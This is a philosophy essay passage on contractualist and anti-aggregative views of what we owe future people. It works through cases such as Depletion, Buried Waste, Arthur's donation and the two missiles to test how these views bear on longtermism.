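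We could try to compare the people who fit the same description under each policy, but the result depends on which descriptions we use. Suppose two people will live in some village whatever we do, one at level 40 and the other at level 90, and our choice determines who they are. If we compare the worse-off villager under each policy, there is no difference. If we compare whoever lives in the house by the river, there may be a difference of 50. And if one policy leads to ten billion people and the other to six billion, four billion people in the larger population have no counterpart in the smaller one.

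Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in her doctoral thesis, *What we owe to future people* (2015), that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem. She published a book of the same title in 2024. Martin counts her as a supporter of Kumar's approach. But in 2016 she argued that people could reasonably reject a principle that left them with lives barely worth living, even if they exist only because of that principle, and that we could not defend ourselves by saying that we caused them to exist.

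On this view, someone's complaint can depend on how badly her life goes, whether or not she could have had a better one. This makes it much easier to attribute the complaint to her, but it also means that people whose lives are good enough have no such complaint. If life in the depleted world were at level 70 instead of 40, many of us would still think that the community should have conserved and given people lives at 90, but it is hard to see who at 70 could complain. Someone whose life goes badly enough, however, might have a complaint against the policy that led to her birth even if she is glad to be alive and nothing could have improved her life. Martin thinks contractualists should look more closely at these non-comparative complaints before giving up, though she has also written about their limits in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* (2024).

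Parfit advised abandoning the impersonalist restriction. Anyone alive today would then have an impartial reason to object to Depletion, because people's lives will go worse if we choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting theory may agree with rule consequentialism, on which we should follow the rules that would have the best results. Abandoning the restriction would also reopen the question of aggregation, because one living person could object that 100 trillion future lives will be worse, and that single complaint would include the sum that anti-aggregationists exclude.

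Each of these repairs has drawbacks, but I think they are more serious for some anti-aggregationists than for others. Someone who rejects summing because of cases like Late Train, and has no deeper commitment to Scanlon's theory, can accept Kumar's standpoints without much difficulty. The repairs are harder to accept for contractualists who think that wrongness consists in being unable to justify ourselves to a particular person.

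### Whether extra people have claims

In Depletion, someone will exist who can complain, but the settlers in New Colony will not exist if we decide against founding it. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) quotes and criticises Finneron-Burns's argument that such people have no claim to exist. She says that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account, which means considering the burdens that a principle would impose on them. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person will never exist and so will bear no burden. On her view, only people who do or will exist can be owed a justification.

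Finneron-Burns adds that existence is not an interest at all. We need to exist to have interests, so never existing cannot be against our interests.

One way to resist is to say that not existing is as good for someone as a life that is neither good nor bad for her. Failing to create a happy person would then harm her as much as reducing her life to that level. Finneron-Burns objects that almost everything we do would be wrong, since almost everything we do prevents some possible person from existing. This does not seem to follow, because on Scanlon's theory a burden gives me no reason to reject a principle if every alternative burdens someone else more. Every alternative also leaves some possible people uncreated, so possible people's complaints may balance. But the complaints of people who do exist would then matter only as tie-breakers, which is hardly better.

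Beard and Kaczmarek therefore argue instead, following Krister Bykvist and Parfit's last paper, that existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. On their view, a person who would be glad to be alive gives us a reason to create her. If we don't, we fail to benefit her when we could have, though they do not say that she suffers a burden. They see nothing in contractualism that forces us to count burdens and ignore benefits of this kind.

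They also point out that we would presumably wrong someone by creating her if her life were terrible. So we cannot disqualify a burden or benefit merely because it comes from being created.

Finneron-Burns answers this by judging each principle by its effects on those who would exist if we followed it. This yields the procreation asymmetry, since miserable people would exist to object and uncreated happy people would not. It also avoids a problem that Hare raises for *moral actualism*, the view that only effects on actual people matter. On that view, whether it would be wrong to create a miserable child depends on whether we create him, because if we don't, he is not actual and nothing counts against creating him.

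Finneron-Burns's position is consistent, and the dispute is about why the people who would exist under the alternative should have no claims. Beard and Kaczmarek think she assumes the answer. They admit that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change her mind, and they describe the denial of such claims as one legitimate position among many.

### A duty to have children?

If possible people have claims to exist, it seems we might have to create them. A couple who do not want children would lose some freedom, sleep and money by having one, while the child would gain a whole life. If we compared these claims in the ordinary way, the couple would often be obliged to have the child.

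Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist differs in kind from a claim to be better off, and that we can give priority to the latter, although they leave open how much. If the priority is absolute, even the slightest burden on the couple overrides the possible child's claim to exist. But then the settlers' claims are also overridden whenever founding the colony would burden anyone at all. If the priority is limited, the settlers' claims might prevail, but so might those of the possible children of couples who would not mind parenthood very much.

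Neither version helps with someone who would be equally content with or without a child. Nothing competes with the child's claim, so she would apparently have to have the child. Beard and Kaczmarek begin to answer this by suggesting that the asymmetry partly reflects prospective parents' interest in deciding for themselves. A woman can have a strong claim to control whether she becomes pregnant even if she would be happy either way. Her claim would block a duty to procreate, but possible people could still have claims in choices that do not force anyone to become a parent.

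Johann Frick, another contractualist, doubts that we should count extra lives at all, citing John Broome's observation about road safety. When we save someone's life, the total well-being of her descendants will usually be far greater than her own, yet we ignore it when we decide how much to spend on safer roads. Beard and Kaczmarek think we ignore it because we know so little about those descendants. When we do know something, as in genetic screening, we take future people's lives into account. This plausibly explains what we do, but a longtermist can't rely on it too much. If we know too little about the descendants of crash survivors to count their lives, it is unclear why we know enough about people a million years from now to count theirs.

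### Permission without a duty

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to argue against deontic longtermism, while accepting that the far future may matter most to how good our options are. Southan illustrates the argument with the example of a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses.

Hiroko is permitted to have no child if her only alternative is a gloriously happy child, and she is permitted to have a mildly happy child if her only alternative is no child. Now suppose she has all three options. Given those two permissions, it is hard to see why she would be wrong to have the mildly happy child instead of the gloriously happy one. Having the gloriously happy child would be better, but not better for anyone in particular.

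Hiroko can repeat this choice. As long as nothing much counts against having another child, she may go on having mildly happy children forever, and the future will be mildly happy instead of glorious. By the same reasoning, we may leave the far future less good than we could have made it.

Mogensen's explanation relies on Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of strength that a moral reason can have. Its *requiring strength* is its power to make an act obligatory, and its *justifying strength* is its power to make an act permissible when other reasons count against it. You may not be required to save a stranger at enormous risk to yourself, but doing so can justify breaking an important promise. If the reason to create happy people has justifying strength but no requiring strength, Hiroko may break promises to have a glorious child, but she is never required to have one.

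The step from two options to three is open to question. Suppose you can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by losing your arms. You may refuse. If you could save only one of them at that cost, you may do so. But if you could save both at the same cost, you may not save just one. So a choice can be permissible when compared with each alternative separately, or within a smaller set of options, but wrong when all of them are available. Mogensen can reply that the child you leave behind has an obvious complaint, but the glorious child Hiroko never has does not. That reply depends on rejecting the kind of claim that Beard and Kaczmarek defend. It is also in tension with the judgment that Mary should have waited until summer, and it faces Thornley's objections to narrow person-affecting views.

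Mogensen says only that his view is plausible at first sight and needs further scrutiny. It applies to making good future lives better, so it does not imply that we may leave people in misery. It also favours the present less than one might expect, since, according to Southan, improving the far future may have enough justifying strength to let us neglect duties to people alive now. A contractualist would find this hard to accept, because a person we leave to die could ask why a benefit that nobody has a claim to should defeat her own claim.

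### What Curran grants

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran avoids all of these disputes by assuming that future people have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as we do, for which she cites Hare and Kumar. This gives longtermists most of what they could want, but she thinks contractualists still have good reason to be suspicious of long-term projects. If she is right, denying future people's claims would only weaken the case for these projects.

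Curran also assumes, as a simplification, that the same number of people will live in the future whatever we do. She says that most projects that shape the far future will also affect how many people live in it, and that a complete contractualist account would have to allow for this. The assumption makes equal standing much easier to apply, because everyone who would live under one option then has a possible counterpart under the other. It also lets us treat a future catastrophe as harming people who would otherwise be all right. But if humanity died out next century, almost all of the people in the longtermist calculation would never be born, and the only claims they could have are claims to exist.

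## When future claims are as serious as present ones

Suppose that future people do have claims, and that we know exactly what each option will lead to. Do anti-aggregative views still favour people alive today?

In a variant of Buried Waste, there is only one person to save today instead of ten. The same thousand people will live near the store in 500 years whatever we do, and they will certainly die if we leave it unsealed. Without time discounting, all 1,001 people have equally strong claims against death.

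Limited aggregation gives the same verdict as in the original case: we add up the thousand claims and seal the waste.

### Breaking the tie

Pairwise comparison does not settle the matter by itself. Whichever of the thousand we compare with the person dying today, we get a tie.

Kamm and Scanlon argue that the tie should break in favour of the larger group. Suppose that Ada is dying now and the waste will kill only Ben, in 2526. We may save either. Now suppose that the waste will also kill Clara. If we were still free to save Ada, Clara could complain that we were deciding as we would have decided without her. Ada's life makes a difference, because if she were not in danger we would have to save the other two, and so does Ben's, because it balances Ada's. Clara's life should matter as much as theirs, so it must at least be able to break the tie. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm 2005)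 describes this as balancing each person on one side against one person on the other and letting those who remain decide, so if a thousand people were on the future side, 999 would remain after one was balanced against Ada.

Non-aggregationists like this procedure because it never involves adding up a thousand deaths. But comparing Clara directly with Ada only gives another tie. Clara's claim is decisive because Ben's has already balanced Ada's, so Ben and Clara together seem to defeat a claim that neither could defeat alone, which is suspiciously close to adding their claims.

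In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) argues that Clara has no such complaint. Even if we may save either side, her presence makes a difference, because anyone who saves Ben must now save her too. Her presence doesn't change which side we must save, but on Kamm and Scanlon's view, neither does the presence of most people in a large group. Once the waste threatens two people, we must seal it, whether or not it also threatens the other 998. Doggett says that if Kamm and Scanlon reply that Clara's presence ought to create a duty to save the larger group, they are merely asserting their conclusion.

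This is an objection to one argument for saving the thousand, and we may be more confident that we should save them than we are in any explanation of why.

### A view on which numbers have no weight

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that we have to save the larger group. He imagines that David needs a whole supply of medicine to survive, while five other people each need only a fifth of it. If someone says that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek asks for whom they are worse. David's death is worse for David, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, but nobody loses five lives. Taurek would flip a coin. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, explains this as a way of showing people equal concern, which requires giving each of them an equal and positive chance of rescue. If we simply save the larger group, David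 has no chance.

The philosopher John T. Sanders, who has also written about Taurek, describes the same coin toss in a choice between one person and ten billion. In the waste case, the toss gives Ada and each of the thousand future people a 50% chance of survival. On average about 500 people die, whereas only one person would die if the waste were sealed. The odds would be the same if the waste threatened 100 trillion people. So on Taurek's view, astronomical numbers make no difference even when every future claim is certain and as serious as any present one. But the view doesn't favour the present either, since Ada's chance is no better than that of someone born in 2480.

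In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) uses a version of this view from the philosopher Weyma Lübbe. It holds that we owe everyone the largest chance we can give to all of them equally, which is one half when two groups conflict. Moreno notes that Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in several European countries, gives patients who need more than one organ the same chance as patients who need only one, even though a different policy might save more people with the same organs.

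She also explains why someone who agrees with Taurek could often support a policy of saving the greater number. Before anyone knows how much medicine they will need, each of the six patients has a five-in-six chance of belonging to the group of five. The policy gives each patient a five-in-six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives them a one-in-two chance, so all six would agree to the policy for their own sake. We cannot reach such an agreement with future generations, because people alive today already know which group they are in.

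Taurek's view is unusual, even among anti-aggregative views. Limited aggregation and pairwise comparison with tie-breaking both allow a vast number of future people to outweigh anyone alive now, if their claims are comparable. Curran says that future people's claims are generally weak only because we are so uncertain how to help them, and she makes an exception for projects that can affect the future with high probability, such as leaving money in trust. If a trust fund grew 1.4% a year faster than the cost of treatment, the price of saving one patient today would save about a thousand in 500 years. Few funds last that long, but if we could rely on this one, and on its patients having claims as strong as anyone's today, both views would imply that we should let today's patient die. Someone in charge of the fund in 2526 might then face the same choice, with another thousand patients 500 years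 away.

### Lesser harms, and Lisa's foundation

The verdicts depend on what the thousand people will suffer. Moreno does not recommend an even lottery when some people have more at stake than others. She would hold a weighted lottery between someone with two broken arms and someone with one, and would perhaps save a person from death rather than cure a broken arm without holding a lottery at all. The table applies the three views to a choice between one death now and a certain harm to each of a thousand people in 500 years.

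| Harm to each of the thousand | Limited aggregation | Pairwise comparison with tie-breaking | Moreno's lottery view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of torture, then death | Save the thousand | Save the thousand | Favour the thousand |
| Death | Save the thousand | Save the thousand | Even lottery |
| Quadriplegia | Save the thousand | Save the one | Probably a lottery weighted towards the one |
| A headache | Save the one | Save the one | Save the one |

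The dates make no difference here, but the third row shows that pairwise comparison favours the present even when the future harm is only somewhat less bad than death.

Lisa's choice between saving one patient and setting up a foundation for minor ailments belongs in the bottom row. Heikkinen says the foundation stands for anything that reliably gives a great many future people a fairly small benefit. Real examples might include promoting good values and improving the way people reason.

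If the foundation treated serious illnesses instead, a limited aggregationist could tell Lisa to set it up. Heikkinen considers whether longtermists should limit their view to favouring future people whose claims are close enough in strength to the strongest present ones. He advises against it because he doubts that many real projects would qualify. The larger the benefit we hope to give people in the far future, the less certain we usually are that they will get it. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue that anti-aggregative views are false.

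### How strong is a claim to exist?

Heikkinen thinks that preventing human extinction may be much like setting up Lisa's foundation. He finds it plausible that bringing someone into existence benefits her, but that this benefit is smaller than that of, for example, escaping extreme poverty. If so, humanity's survival would reliably produce an enormous number of moderate benefits, and an anti-aggregationist might have to help people who are poor today instead of preventing extinction.

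Many people deny that existence benefits anyone. Heikkinen replies that this doesn't help the longtermist, since our reasons to keep humanity going for a very long time may then be weak anyway.

A critic could also object that existence is the greatest benefit, because it includes all the others. Suppose that a good year of life is worth 60 units of well-being and a year in extreme poverty is worth 30. If we lift a 30-year-old woman out of poverty for her remaining fifty years, she gains 1,500 units. Someone who comes into existence and has eighty good years gains 4,800. On this measure, the person created benefits more than three times as much as the woman lifted out of poverty.

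But the measure also implies that a claim to exist is stronger than most claims against death. A 30-year-old who dies instead of living another fifty good years loses 3,000 units. If 4,800 units gave a possible person a correspondingly strong claim, pairwise comparison would require us to create one happy person rather than save the 30-year-old. Hardly anyone believes that, and even most people who think it is good to create happy people do not.

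So if there are claims to exist, their strength can't depend only on how much well-being the lives would contain. Heikkinen could say that it also matters what happens to someone if we refuse to help. The woman will stay poor, whereas a person we never create will not go without anything. This explanation seems more plausible to me than the claim that existence is a smaller benefit. It also resembles the priority that Beard and Kaczmarek give to claims to be better off, and it would apply even if existence were the largest benefit.

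Even if Heikkinen is right about the size of the benefit, limited aggregation may not support his conclusion. On pairwise comparison, the poor woman's claim wins as long as it is stronger than each competing claim to exist, but on limited aggregation it also matters how much stronger it is. If a claim to exist were half as strong as hers, it would presumably be relevant, and three possible people would outweigh her. The comparison with Lisa's foundation works only if an entire life is as trivial next to an escape from poverty as a minor ailment is next to death. Heikkinen does not argue for anything so extreme, and a "moderate" benefit does not sound trivial.

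Voorhoeve's account of relevance is not much help here, because it depends on whether someone could permissibly refuse to give up a benefit for another person's sake, and nobody can ever give up coming into existence.

### Moreno's argument for the medium term

Moreno first argues that non-aggregationists should focus on the far future, then explains why they should not. Her strong non-aggregationism follows Taurek in holding that an outcome can be better only from some person's point of view. On this view, when people's claims differ in strength, we should look for the strongest individual claim rather than the largest group.

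She says a claim is stronger if we can benefit the person more, and perhaps also if the person is already worse off. Raising someone's well-being from −20 to −10 might have priority over raising someone else's from −10 to 0, even though each gains the same amount. Since nearly everyone who will ever live may live in the future, the person we could benefit most and the person with the worst life are both very likely to be future people.

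The number of people can matter even if we don't add their claims together, because a larger group is more likely to include the person with the worst life. Similarly, a thousand rolls of a die are more likely to produce an extreme result than two rolls. If 100 trillion people are still to come, eight billion are alive now, and each is equally likely to have the worst life, there is a 99.992% chance that the worst life belongs to someone not yet born.

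So far, Moreno has considered only how much we would help someone if we succeeded. She then includes the probability of success. Suppose we can either reduce A's risk of death by 0.00001 or save B from paraplegia for certain. A has more at stake, but we should help B, because we can do so little for A. People in the far future are generally in A's position. We can be fairly sure that a donation will protect someone from malaria this year, but not that anything we do will help a particular person in ten thousand years. Present and near-future claims are therefore stronger when measured ex ante, by the change in each person's prospects.

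Ex post claims, which belong to whoever would turn out to gain, require another step. Moreno compares two cases. In the first, a thousand people are on a ship that may sink, and we can reduce the probability that it sinks by 0.001. In the second, a thousand people have a dangerous disease, and a drug reduces each person's risk of death by 0.001, independently of the others. In both cases, each person gets the same ex ante benefit, and we save one person in expectation. But the chance of saving anyone is 0.001 in the ship case and about 0.63 in the drug case.

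A larger group can therefore matter ex post even if we never add up claims. Suppose we could either relieve one person's medium pain for certain or give each of 100,000 others an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of relief from intense pain. Someone in the large group will almost certainly gain more than the one person would have. If efforts to shape the far future worked like this, Moreno thinks, the ex post view would probably support a long-term focus. But she believes they mostly resemble the ship. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and a misaligned superintelligent AI would affect all of them together, so the ex post view agrees with the ex ante one in these cases.

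Moreno suggests that the next few centuries could be a "sweet spot" for non-aggregationists. Many more people may live then than are alive today, so some of the strongest claims are likely to be theirs, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them. She therefore does not conclude that we should help only people alive now. Non-aggregationists could also support work on extinction risks if it were likely enough to succeed.

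This last step is less convincing than the others. If ten billion people live in each of the next three centuries, they will outnumber people alive now by about four to one. That makes it fairly likely that the worst life among all these people is a future one, but not that it is much worse than the worst life today. Some of the eight billion people alive now are probably already suffering about as much as a human being can. If so, looking further ahead lowers our chance of success and only adds claims of about the same strength, which is no advantage on a view that ignores numbers. Much stronger claims would have to come from future beings who could suffer far more than we can. The future individuals Moreno mentions include animals and possibly digital minds, but she doesn't argue that any of them could suffer more than people do now.

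### Futures of extreme suffering

Anti-aggregationists may have more reason to worry about terrible futures than about an empty one. The claims at stake in extinction include a vast number of claims to exist, but these may be weak or not real claims at all. In a future of extreme suffering, people would have claims against harms at least as bad as any we suffer. We could count those claims under limited aggregation, and a single one might defeat a present claim under pairwise comparison.

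Heikkinen suggests that longtermists who require future claims to be comparable with present ones might therefore shift their attention to *suffering risks*, the risks that the very worst kinds of future come about. Moreno gives a related argument, which depends on the assumption that relieving a certain amount of suffering matters more than providing the same amount of happiness. Someone who adds up benefits may still prefer to make people happy, if there are enough of them. A non-aggregationist cannot let a trillion small gains in happiness outweigh one person's agony, so she will have reason to focus on suffering more often.

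Even when future claims are as serious as present ones, non-aggregationists might not give the long-term future much priority. If they compare claims one pair at a time, a galaxy full of people in agony has no stronger claim against someone facing death now than one such person has. The scale of a terrible future matters only as a tie-breaker, when someone in the present has an equally strong claim, such as a person being tortured today. Limited aggregation gives more weight to scale.

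Heikkinen also doubts whether ex ante views support the shift. Suppose we know for certain that a billion people will live in agony in the year 3000 unless we act now, but we don't know who they will be. We could describe acting as giving a definite benefit to the people who will exist, or as giving a vast number of possible people a tiny chance of benefiting. If the second description is right, no possible person has more than a minute claim ex ante, even though a billion people are certain to suffer unless we act. Heikkinen leaves open which description is right, but notes that if it is the second, ex ante anti-aggregative views may disagree with longtermists even about suffering risks.

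The same doubt applies to the thousand deaths in 500 years. I stipulated that the same thousand people would live near the waste whatever we did, but an ex ante theorist can still ask how likely each of them is to exist, given what we know now. One couple could conceive more than 70 trillion genetically different children, so even a child born next year had almost no chance of existing a few years ago. If this made her claim negligible, it would hardly matter if we buried something today that was certain to poison her when she was five. It seems more reasonable not to use names to identify people who don't exist yet.

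An ex ante theorist could instead use Kumar's standpoints and ask about the prospects of whoever will be living in the year 3000. If ten billion people will be alive then and a billion of them will be in agony, each standpoint carries a one-in-ten risk of agony. A claim against that risk is a tenth as strong as a claim against certain agony, and might well be relevant to a present person's claim against death.

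## When each future person gains only a tiny chance

A one-in-ten risk of agony is a serious matter for anyone who faces it. But most projects for improving the far future would change each person's chances by much less than one in ten, because we have so little control over what happens then. On the ex ante view, this weakens each person's claim in direct proportion. If a project affects someone's risk of a single harm, then

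strength of her claim = (risk without the project − risk with it) × size of the harm

When a person's future is uncertain, the strength of her claim depends on the difference the project makes to her expected well-being. A drug that cuts her risk of death from 3% to 1% gives her a claim one-fiftieth as strong as a claim against certain death, and so does a drug that cuts it from 93% to 91%.

### Arthur's donation

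Curran applies this to a case she calls Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can afford only one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients who have exhausted every other option, and who will certainly die without the treatment but almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk.

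The research saves more lives in expectation:

10⁸ × (10⁻⁶ − 5 × 10⁻⁷) = 50

That is forty more than the treatment saves, so someone who adds up everyone's claims will fund the research.

But the donation raises each of the 100 million people's chance of survival by only one in two million. (Curran at one point describes their claims as being against a one-in-a-million risk, but that is the whole risk, and the donation removes only half of it.) If death would cost each person fifty years, the research gives each citizen about thirteen minutes of expected life, while the treatment gives each patient nearly all of the fifty years. So ex ante, Catastrophic Risk closely resembles Late Train.

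A non-aggregationist compares one patient with one citizen at a time. The patient's claim is about two million times as strong, so Arthur must pay for the treatment. This would be true even if there were only one patient, or if the catastrophe threatened 100 trillion people. It also means that funding the research is wrong, not just that Arthur has no duty to fund it.

A limited aggregationist counts the citizens' claims only if they are relevant. If they are, together they weigh as much as fifty claims against certain death, so they outweigh the ten patients' claims.

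### Risky Rescue

Curran argues that they are not relevant. Her main argument uses the Sacrifice Test, which depends on whether someone could permissibly refuse to bear the lesser burden for the other person's sake. She imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. No one else is around, and the child will probably suffocate without his help. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it. No vehicle is in sight, but if he crosses, there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him.

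Most of us think Harry must cross. If he must, a claim to be spared a tiny risk of death fails the test when it competes with a claim to be spared near-certain death. Arthur should then ignore the citizens' claims, just as the bystander ignores the passengers' claims in Late Train.

The risk in Arthur's case, one in two million, is small enough for the comparison. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. Arthur's case therefore involves about the same risk as five car trips, and hardly anyone thinks we may refuse to make five car trips to save a dying stranger.

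Curran concedes that people might react differently to a more abstract case, in which Harry had to enter a lottery with a tiny chance of death to save the child. She isn't sure she would, and thinks we should give more weight to how we approach risk in everyday life, especially if we want a theory we can use.

She also thinks the usual reasons for not adding claims apply here. No one will experience the sum of 100 million slight changes in prospects. And if we weigh such changes against a patient's death, we seem not to take seriously what he has to lose.

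However, Harry is the only person who takes a risk in Risky Rescue. Suppose that all 100 million citizens had to run a one-in-two-million risk of death to save the same ten patients. On average, fifty citizens would die, and it is much less clear that they would be required to take the risk. A limited aggregationist can reply that relevance depends on comparing one person's claim with another's, and that a citizen's claim gets no stronger because many others have similar claims. This position is consistent, but it implies that each person can be required to take a risk even when, if everyone takes it, far more people are expected to die than be saved.

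Greaves and MacAskill raised a different worry about tiny benefits in 2019. Someone who votes, joins an important protest, cuts her carbon emissions or fights for Britain in the Second World War gives any particular person only a minute benefit ex ante. Yet in at least some of these cases she clearly has a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that small benefits do matter under limited aggregation, but whether they create a duty depends on what they compete with. We may have a duty to vote on an ordinary day, but not if voting means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. He adds that everyone, including full aggregationists, finds it hard to explain why we should contribute to a collective effort when our own contribution seems to make no difference.

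### Larger risks

The risk in Arthur's case starts at one in a million, and many longtermists think the real risks are much higher. Curran replies that this doesn't matter, because a claim depends on how much we can reduce the risk. A donation that cuts a risk from 20% to 19.99995% gives each person the same thirteen minutes.

She allows one exception. If future people face a large risk, they can expect to be badly off, and we might therefore give their claims extra weight. But the weight would have to be enormous. Even if we multiplied each citizen's claim by a hundred, the patient's claim would still be 20,000 times as strong.

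The argument also does not depend on the beneficiaries living in the future, since Arthur's 100 million people are alive now. Curran acknowledges that her reasoning probably also implies that many ordinary precautions against natural disasters are wrong when the money could save identifiable patients, and that some readers will take this as evidence against anti-aggregative views.

### Sarah's Choice

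Heikkinen's example of Sarah shows that the people who could be helped now don't have to be dying. Sarah has a million dollars and must choose between GiveDirectly and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Through GiveDirectly, she could give a thousand very poor households about $1,000 each for certain.

Suppose that a cash transfer is worth as much to its recipient as a month of good life, and that safe AI is worth fifty good years to each future person. The recipient then has a stronger claim than any future person unless the donation to AI safety has at least a one-in-600 chance of making AI safe. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a million dollars would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one in a hundred million, which is worth sixteen seconds of good life to each future person. Heikkinen concludes that the most plausible anti-aggregative views imply that Sarah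 should give to GiveDirectly.

### People who will probably never exist

These calculations take it for granted that each future person will exist. If she might not, and can benefit only if she does, the strength of her claim becomes

chance that she exists × reduction in her risk if she does × size of the harm

For any one possible person, the first of these numbers is tiny. If a couple will have one child out of 70 trillion possible children, a project that would have given their actual child thirteen minutes of expected life gives each possible child about a hundredth of a nanosecond. For people born several centuries from now, we cannot even say who the parents will be.

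Kumar's standpoints would avoid this result, but they fit awkwardly with the ex ante view. "Whoever lives in this house in the year 3000" refers to different people depending on who meets whom before then, so anyone who reasons about that person's prospects has already partly adopted the ex post view. Curran avoids the difficulty by setting non-identity aside.

### Why prospects might matter

Measuring claims by people's prospects makes future people's claims very weak. The most influential argument for measuring them this way comes from Johann Frick's 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk*. In Heikkinen's simplified version, a million children will die of a disease unless we vaccinate them all. Programme A works in 99% of cases, so 10,000 children will die, but we don't know which. Programme B works for everyone, but has a fatal side effect in children with a certain gene, and we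 know which 10,000 children have it. We have to give everyone the same vaccine, because otherwise we won't reach herd immunity and all the children will die.

Most people prefer A, although 10,000 children die under either programme. Heikkinen says that ex post views cannot explain this preference, since the outcomes are alike in every way relevant to those views. The ex ante view can explain it, because under A each child has a claim against a 1% risk of death, whereas under B 10,000 children have claims against certain death.

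Frick's original case also includes a vaccine that saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument for instead choosing a slightly risky vaccine that leaves 99.9% of children in full health but has a 0.1% chance of failing each child. Suppose life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to Ann, one of the children, on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. The safe vaccine gives her 8, while the risky one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. If we choose it, we can tell every child, including those who later die, that we did what was best for her given what we knew.

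An ex post contractualist has to choose the vaccine that paralyses a million legs. If she uses the risky vaccine instead, some children will almost certainly die, and their claims are stronger than anyone's claim to avoid a paralysed leg.

I find Frick's argument persuasive, but it supports only the principle that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative (the *ex ante Pareto principle*). That principle doesn't apply to Arthur's choice, because the treatment is better for the patients and the research is better for everyone else.

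For such choices, Frick relies on a case about miners. Jones is trapped in a mineshaft and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for a hundred other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two of them on average. Frick first compares Jones with one of the other miners. We should clearly save Jones from certain death rather than cut one man's risk by two percentage points. None of the others has a stronger claim than that man, so if we may not add their claims together, we should still save Jones when there are a hundred of them.

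### Two missiles

Suppose two missiles are circling the earth. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. The other will kill a thousand of the four billion people who live in cities, but no one can tell which thousand. We can shoot down only one missile.

Each city dweller faces a one-in-four-million risk of death, while Bob faces certain death. On the ex ante view, Bob's claim outweighs any one of theirs, and if such small risks are not relevant to certain death, we may not add the city dwellers' claims together. So we must save Bob and let a thousand people die. Arthur's case involves a gamble, but here the thousand deaths are certain if we save Bob.

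Francis considers a similar choice between saving Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. He grants that it may matter that Ted is certain to die while each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, but not enough to justify saving one life instead of 800. In a more extreme case, a lottery will choose a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy to be killed. Each person there faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is presumably irrelevant when compared with the certain loss of a hand. If so, the ex ante view implies that we should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives.

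In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses a similar case of Otsuka's, which contrasts a named man in Florida who will lose a leg with forty million Californians who each face a small risk of death. According to Francis, Steuwer thinks an ex ante theorist can defend saving the identified person in such cases, at least when the lottery is truly random. On this view, saying that 800 New Yorkers will die if we save Ted assumes that we should look at the outcome, when we could equally say that eight million people will each run a small risk. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that we don't beg any questions by caring about the 800 deaths.

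Many people give more to a sick child with a name and a photograph than to a larger number of anonymous ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The suspicion that the ex ante view turns this bias into a principle is slightly unfair, because the view favours people on whom a risk is concentrated, whether or not we know their names. Francis also describes a choice between a hundred Texans who face certain death and eight million New Yorkers who face a shared one-in-ten-thousand risk. We know all of them by name, and the ex ante view still favours the Texans. But when a given number of people are going to die, finding out who they are concentrates the risk on them.

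### What we happen to know

Rüger uses this to argue against Frick. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail for exactly a thousand of a million children. We tested every child and identified the thousand, but our computer broke down and we lost their names before we could tell anyone. On the ex ante view, each child now has only a 0.1% risk of death, so we may use this vaccine rather than the one that paralyses a leg. If someone repairs the computer, a thousand children have claims against certain death and we may not use the vaccine, although nothing about it or the children has changed.

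His other example involves a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, where the glass will stop the bullets but flying splinters will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5 for life. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the ordinary one, each hostage's expected well-being is

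- 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box
- 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others

So on the ex ante view, you should let someone die to spare 25 people a fairly minor harm. If only 19 others were in heavy glass, you should save that person's life instead. Rüger objects that the number of people should not change the verdict on a view that rejects adding up harms, since no one in heavy glass suffers any more when there are more of them.

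Frick can reply that every hostage would want you to let the villain shoot at the ordinary box. He also limits how far we can benefit from our own ignorance by asking whether we have done as much as we reasonably should to find out who is at risk. But nobody can find out who will be living in a thousand years. So even harms that are certain to happen in the far future will give no particular person a strong claim, unless we identify people by description.

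These objections count against the ex ante view in general, but not necessarily against its verdict on Catastrophic Risk. The catastrophe would kill everyone, so Arthur knows who would die if it happened, and each of the 100 million people faces the same risk however we describe them. Someone could reject the ex ante view because of the two missiles and still agree that Arthur should treat the patients. Curran argues that he should do so on the ex post view too.

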